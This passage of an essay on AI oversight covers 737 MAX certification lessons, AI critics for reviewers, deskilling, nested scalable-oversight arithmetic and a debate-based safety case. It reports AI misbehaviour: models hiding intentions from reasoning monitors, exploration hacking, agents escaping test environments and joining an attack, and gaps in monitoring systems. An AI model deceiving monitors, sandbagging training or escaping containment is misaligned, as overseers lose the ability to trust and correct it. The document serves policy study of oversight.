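Boeing employees who worked on the agency's behalf had some of the knowledge it lacked. The House committee found that these employees had raised safety concerns inside the company but had not passed them on to the agency because no rule required it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of them reported "undue pressure". More knowledge would not have solved every problem, because in some other disputes over Boeing aircraft, the agency's senior managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with the company.

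Delegation is not always reckless. US airlines had a single passenger death between 2010 and 2018, under a system in which manufacturers' employees often did more than 90% of the certification work. An international panel that reviewed the MAX concluded, in a passage quoted in AVweb's *Review Panel*, that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the agency stays involved. But the agency knew too little about MCAS, and did too little, to assess it independently. The panel also found that the agency had only two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new to the work.

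An AI regulator will probably have to let developers run most of their own tests, since they have the computers and the engineers. The 737 MAX case suggests that the regulator should run some of the tests for new and dangerous abilities itself, even if it does them less well, so that its staff learn enough to question the rest. It could also require the developer's testers to report safety concerns to it directly. Neither step guarantees independence. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

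### Critiques written by AI

More staff and better access do not help much when the work is too long or too difficult for a person to check. A model can read all of it, and might show the reviewer where to look. Saunders and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained language models to criticise short summaries of a text, and gave the critiques to people who were looking for flaws. These people found about 50% more flaws than people without critiques. The critiques also helped people find flaws in summaries that others had written to mislead.

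Saunders and colleagues also found that models could sometimes correctly classify an answer as bad without being able to write a critique that identified the flaw. A human reviewer who is told only that an answer may be bad can do little except check it more closely.

For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them, then trained a critic model on these examples. The critic caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that weren't there. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false reports. Their main contribution was therefore to reject bad criticisms, which is much easier than finding bugs but still requires being able to read the code.

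The way a model presents its help also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that an AI assistant made people more accurate at checking factual claims. But people relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They were better at judging when to trust it if they saw only the search results and evidence it had found. Elasky and colleagues found something similar in their 2026 experiments with model judges, where a critic helped only the judges that treated its objections as claims to check.

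This suggests that a regulator should use a model to find the page of a safety case where two test results conflict, and let an official decide what the conflict means. Asking the model whether the safety case is sound would be riskier. A person can also usually confirm a flaw in a summary or a bug in code once someone points it out. But if a critic warned that a test was too easy to reveal a model's real abilities, an official might be no better at judging the warning than she was at judging the test.

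### Which decisions could a regulator hand over?

Some regulators already rely on software for work that people could not do by hand. The body that oversees US stockbrokers uses algorithms to search trading records for signs of manipulation. In June 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa to help them read and summarise documents. The following month, CNN reported staff complaints that Elsa had made up studies.

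Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, suggests adapting the rules of US administrative law to decide what to hand over to AIs. Legislatures have long delegated decisions to agencies that know more than they do and may drift from their purpose. Courts review the agencies' decisions, though judges often can't tell whether those decisions were technically correct.

| Rule for agencies | Possible rule for an AI |
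|---|---|
| Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow | Give the AI a limited task with a clear aim |
| Congress must be explicit when it delegates "major questions" | Keep the gravest decisions, such as the military use of autonomous AI, under close human direction |
| An agency must consider the evidence and give its true reasons | Make the AI follow a set process and record its reasons |
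| An agency must let the people affected comment on a proposed rule | Make the AI consider human comments and respond to them |

In one of Caputo's examples, someone must decide how dangerous a model has to look before it gets a full evaluation. If its instructions were clear enough, an AI could do the research and propose a threshold, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject the proposal. In another example, an AI decides how to divide a limited team of testers among many possible risks, but has to explain its choices and get a person's approval for any large shift.

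Caputo also mentions a 2024 Supreme Court decision that courts should not defer to an agency's reading of the law that gives it power. By the same logic, an AI working for a regulator should not decide the limits of its own task.

The requirement to give reasons is the hardest to transfer to AI. A court can throw out an agency's decision if the agency made up its justification afterwards, and officials' emails and memos may reveal that it did. A model can produce a plausible reason for almost any decision, and that reason may have little to do with how it reached the decision. Caputo hopes that reading models' reasoning and inspecting their internal states could eventually give people a better view of models than they have of human agencies. That may be possible, but models have already learned to hide their intentions when developers trained them against a monitor that read their reasoning.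 Caputo presents the scheme as a preliminary sketch and notes that administrative law often doesn't fit the problems of AI.

### Borrowing the developer's own model

The most capable AI reviewers come from the companies that an AI regulator would oversee. If the EU's AI Office used a developer's model to review that developer's safety case, the model might miss the same problems that the safety case missed, particularly if the developer had used the model to write the safety case. The office would also have to trust that the developer had not trained the model, deliberately or by accident, to assess the developer too favorably.

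The developer could also engage in judge hacking without retraining any model. With its own copy of the reviewing model, it could try many wordings of a flawed safety case in private and submit only one that the model approved.

A regulator could still use AI. It could use a rival company's model, or an openly available one that it runs on its own computers and adapts in secret so that developers can't practise on an exact copy. These models might be less capable, and models from different companies can still share mistakes because they learn from similar text. The regulator could therefore test any model it uses for reviews on old safety cases with planted flaws, as it might test a human auditor. It could also ignore any objection or reassurance that the model can't support with evidence the regulator's staff can check.

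### Losing the skill to check

All these safeguards depend on people who can still recognise a mistake. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an essay from July 2026, argues that overseers keep their skill through practice, and that AI is taking over the work that gave them this practice. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may lose the ability to notice a missing clause. On this view, a better model can make oversight worse, because people hand over more of the work and get less practice.

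One of the two separate problems the essay describes is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine that is usually right. In the flight-simulator studies it cites, professional pilots failed to catch an automated system's errors about 55% of the time. They had the information they needed to catch them, so the studies show misplaced trust rather than lost skill.

Some direct evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. The researchers looked only at examinations the doctors did without the tool. The doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the tool was introduced, and in 22.4% in the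 three months after. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, and other changes, such as a heavier workload, might explain some of the fall.

Newcomers may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a randomised experiment at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill a reviewer needs most. Programmers who had asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had mostly asked it for finished code. The experiment covered one short task, so it can't show what happens over a career.

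The World Economic Forum essay recommends regular practice without AI, much as pilots must sometimes fly without the autopilot. A regulator could have its staff review every tenth safety case and write down their conclusions before they see the model's comments. This would keep them in practice and show how often the model finds a flaw they missed, and how often its comments lead them to drop a correct objection.

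## What happens when one weak overseer relies on another?

In AI, the two kinds of oversight form a chain. A regulator oversees a developer, the developer's staff and monitoring models oversee its AI, and most of what the regulator knows about the AI comes from the developer. If the staff miss a fault, they will assure the regulator in good faith that the model is safe. Signed records and fines for lying offer little protection against this, because the records are genuine and nobody has lied.

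The developer's own oversight may have several links. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a chain that runs from a model's internal computation to its written reasoning, then to a monitor that reads the reasoning. Suppose the written reasoning reveals 80% of the model's violations and the monitor recognises half of those, so that the developer learns of 40%. If the developer honestly reports 12 violations in a quarter, the true number is probably about 30, but the regulator can't work that out unless someone has measured what share of violations the monitor misses.

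### Learning of a failure two levels down

In October, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported gaps in the system OpenAI had used to monitor its own AI agents. A company's list of incidents includes only what the company noticed, so it can't show what such gaps let through. Rein and Kaufman, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, therefore had to examine the monitoring system itself. They had three weeks, access to internal code, and interviews with about a dozen OpenAI staff. A regulator would need similar access and people who could use it.

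OpenAI says it has since fixed the vulnerabilities in its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). A regulator who accepts OpenAI's claim is again relying on the developer's word.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November. The suit alleges that the company told state investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. If those numbers are right, the investigators learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did. But they started late, with a subpoena dated 30 September, more than two months after the attack on Hugging Face (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative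 Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

California and OpenAI disagree about how much the company has shared. In its complaint, California accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says it has been transparent and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A stricter duty to report could settle that kind of dispute, but it would not uncover incidents that OpenAI's own monitors had missed.

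A regulator could estimate how many incidents a company misses by planting fake ones, just as she might plant faults to test an auditor. Developers already test their monitors on staged records of harmful actions. The regulator could write 50 such records herself, secretly mix them with real ones, and count how many the company reports. If it reports 20 of the 50, she should multiply its count of real incidents by about 2.5. That estimate would still be too low if real misbehaviour is harder to spot than the staged kind, or if some of the agents' work never reaches the monitors.

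The regulator can also test the model directly. If the developer's oversight catches 80% of serious faults and she relies on it alone, the other 20% go undetected. If her own tests find 30% of the faults the developer missed, only 14% go undetected. But if she repeats the developer's tests, she will probably miss the same faults, and the figure will stay close to 20%.

### One large gap or several small ones

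Some researchers hope to use chains of overseers deliberately. In nested oversight, people use a model they trust to oversee a somewhat stronger one. If that works, they trust the stronger model to oversee an even stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate when this would succeed.

They treat each step as a game between an overseer and a stronger model that tries to defeat it. They score both with Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. The overseer's chance of winning is

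P = 1 / (1 + 10^((M − O)/400))

where O is the overseer's rating and M is the model's. Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. An overseer that is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven, or about 9%.

Engels and colleagues give each model a rating for general capability and separate ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight. They assume that a model needs some minimum capability before it can play a game. Above that minimum, its skill rises steadily with general capability until extra capability stops helping. A weaker model can therefore oversee a stronger one if overseeing is sufficiently easier than evading.

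Let A be the overseer's advantage, in points, over an equally capable opponent, and let D be the gap in general capability between the first trusted model and the final one. If each extra point of capability adds one point to both skills, and people divide the gap into n equal steps, the chance that every step succeeds is

[1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]ⁿ

For example, suppose the gap is 800 points and the overseer's advantage is 400:

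| Number of steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 320 | 86% | 23% |

Smaller steps are easier, but each added step is another chance to fail. In this example four steps work best, and the chain still fails two times out of three. Without the 400-point advantage, splitting the gap would lower the success rate from 1% with one step to 0.8% with two. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is always best when the overseer has no advantage over an equally capable opponent.

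Errors accumulate along a chain of overseers even when each one is good. Three steps that each succeed independently 90% of the time all succeed only 73% of the time, and ten such steps only 35%. For a three-step chain to succeed 90% of the time, each step must succeed about 96.5% of the time.

These figures assume that the steps fail independently, which Engels and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong. If the same rare condition made all three steps fail, the chain would succeed 90% of the time instead of 73%. But a step might also appear to succeed while leaving a small fault in the new overseer, which would make every later step less reliable.

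Developers would also have to repeat the process as they built new models. If each attempt carried a 10% chance of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control would fall below half after seven attempts, or three and a half years at two attempts a year. With a 1% risk, that would take 69 attempts, or more than thirty years at the same rate. Engels and colleagues therefore argue that how often developers take the risk matters as well as its size, and that good policy might reduce how often they take it. A regulator who can't judge any particular attempt might still limit how often developers make one.

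To estimate the ratings for debate, Engels and colleagues had language models argue opposite answers over three rounds, with a model as judge. On most question sets, more capable models were better judges but were no better at defeating the judge when they debated. The researchers find this promising because it suggests that a good judge might cope with very persuasive debaters. But even with the best number of steps, they estimate a success rate of only 51.7% at a gap of 400 points, compared with 50% for a judge who picks a side at random.

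That estimate is also an extrapolation. The models' general ratings all lay within 274 points of each other, so the researchers had to extend their fitted lines to reach a gap of 400. They drew only 20 questions from each set, and they tested single steps rather than a chain of them. The study is more useful for showing what a developer would have to measure than for predicting whether nested debate will work.

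### A safety case that rests on debate

If a developer supervised a model through debate, a regulator might have to decide whether the supervision was good enough. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument the developer would have to make. Everyone who wrote it worked at Britain's AI Security Institute.

The developer in their sketch wants an AI agent, slightly better than people at the work, to do some of the company's own AI research. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, in place of one or two weeks of human work, and sends back something like a research paper. The developer then resets the data centre. The main worry is that the agent could sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The developer can't argue that the agent lacks the ability to do harm, as in the safety case for a less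 capable model, so it has to argue that the agent is honest. It makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. An agent that plays this well gives correct answers, apart from a small share of mistakes.
3. That share stays small in use, because the developer keeps training the agent through debate.
4. So few mistakes cannot cause unacceptable harm.

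The first claim could fail through exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying certain winning arguments in training so that training never strengthens them. Its scores would level off as if it had learned all it could. Buhl and colleagues have several ideas for detecting this, such as training only the opponent for longer and seeing whether it starts winning much more often. They say nobody yet knows how to rule it out, and call this a major gap in their argument.

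The second claim is hard to support because people can't check the agent's answers directly. The sketch therefore compares debate with an imaginary procedure that would follow every argument and counterargument to its end and put each one to a judge. Running that procedure would take far too much computation. The developer would need a proof that a single debate gives nearly the same answers as the full procedure, and reasons to believe that the full procedure finds the truth. The judge in both is a model that imitates human judges. Those people might make systematic mistakes, and the model might also imitate them badly.

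The fourth claim needs a calculation. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run, bad actions occur independently, and sabotage would require 50 of them. If 0.1% of actions are bad, the developer should expect 10 in a run, and 50 would be almost impossible. If 0.5% are bad, the chance of at least 50 is about even. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every mistake does as much harm as it could. An official can easily check the arithmetic, but the error rate comes from the first three claims.

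Even a sound safety case might not stay sound. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts for the same institute and, in *Loss of Oversight*, identified more than twenty ways in which oversight of AI could get worse. Current methods depend on features that future models may lack, such as reasoning in text that people can read, and new methods are not yet mature enough to take over. The experts disagree about whether some changes will happen, such as a general move to models that reason in internal states instead of text. A regulator could require a developer to list the features its safety case depends on and to report when one of them changes.

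The table breaks the four claims into six things an official would have to accept.

| What she would have to accept | What she could check | What she would have to take on trust | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent plays the debate game as well as it can | The proof that such play is feasible, and the training records | That the agent did not avoid some winning arguments | Taylor and colleagues report that models' gaming of tests already threatens some audits |
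| Correct answers are the best way to win | The mathematics, with outside help | That the proof covers the agent's research questions | The corrected proof covers only stable arguments, and a critic at Google DeepMind learned to bluff a weakened judge |
| The judges make few systematic mistakes | Trial debates on questions with known answers | The judges' accuracy on other questions | People who read debates on technical subjects were right only 58% of the time |
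| The agent stays honest in use | Signed logs of the continued training | That debate will catch new kinds of mistake | Taylor and colleagues expect current oversight to weaken unless someone intervenes |
| A few mistakes cannot add up to sabotage | The arithmetic | How many bad actions sabotage would take | About 700 agents joined the July attack, according to the complaint that Xinhua describes, so agents may act together |
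| The company follows the procedure and the data centre is sealed | The premises, by inspection | What happens between inspections | OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment, as Boone reports |

The developer knows some of the things in the third column, such as what happened between inspections, so the law can punish it for lying about them. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the developer could also commit to regular outside checks that it is following the procedure. But the developer doesn't know whether the agent avoided certain arguments in training, or how many bad actions sabotage would take. If it sincerely believed that both answers were reassuring, as it might, a penalty for lying wouldn't help the regulator.

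The evidence in the last column comes from other systems, so it does not test this safety case. The data centre in the sketch would have no outside connection, so it should be harder for an agent to escape than OpenAI's test environment was. The 58% comes from members of the public reading short debates, whereas a developer could choose and train its judges. However, a regulator should expect the developer to explain why its procedure would do better.

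Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. Developers have made little more progress with less ambitious arguments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that nobody had yet demonstrated a safety case based on AI control, which doesn't require the model to be trustworthy. If British ministers asked the AI Security Institute to assess a debate-based safety case, its researchers would understand the method unusually well, but one of them, Geoffrey Irving, helped to invent it.

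The sketch also covers only work where it would take many bad actions to cause harm. For work where a single action could cause a disaster, Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers might run the debate on each proposed action before the agent takes it. This would make mistakes rarer, but they acknowledge that it would not fully solve the problem.
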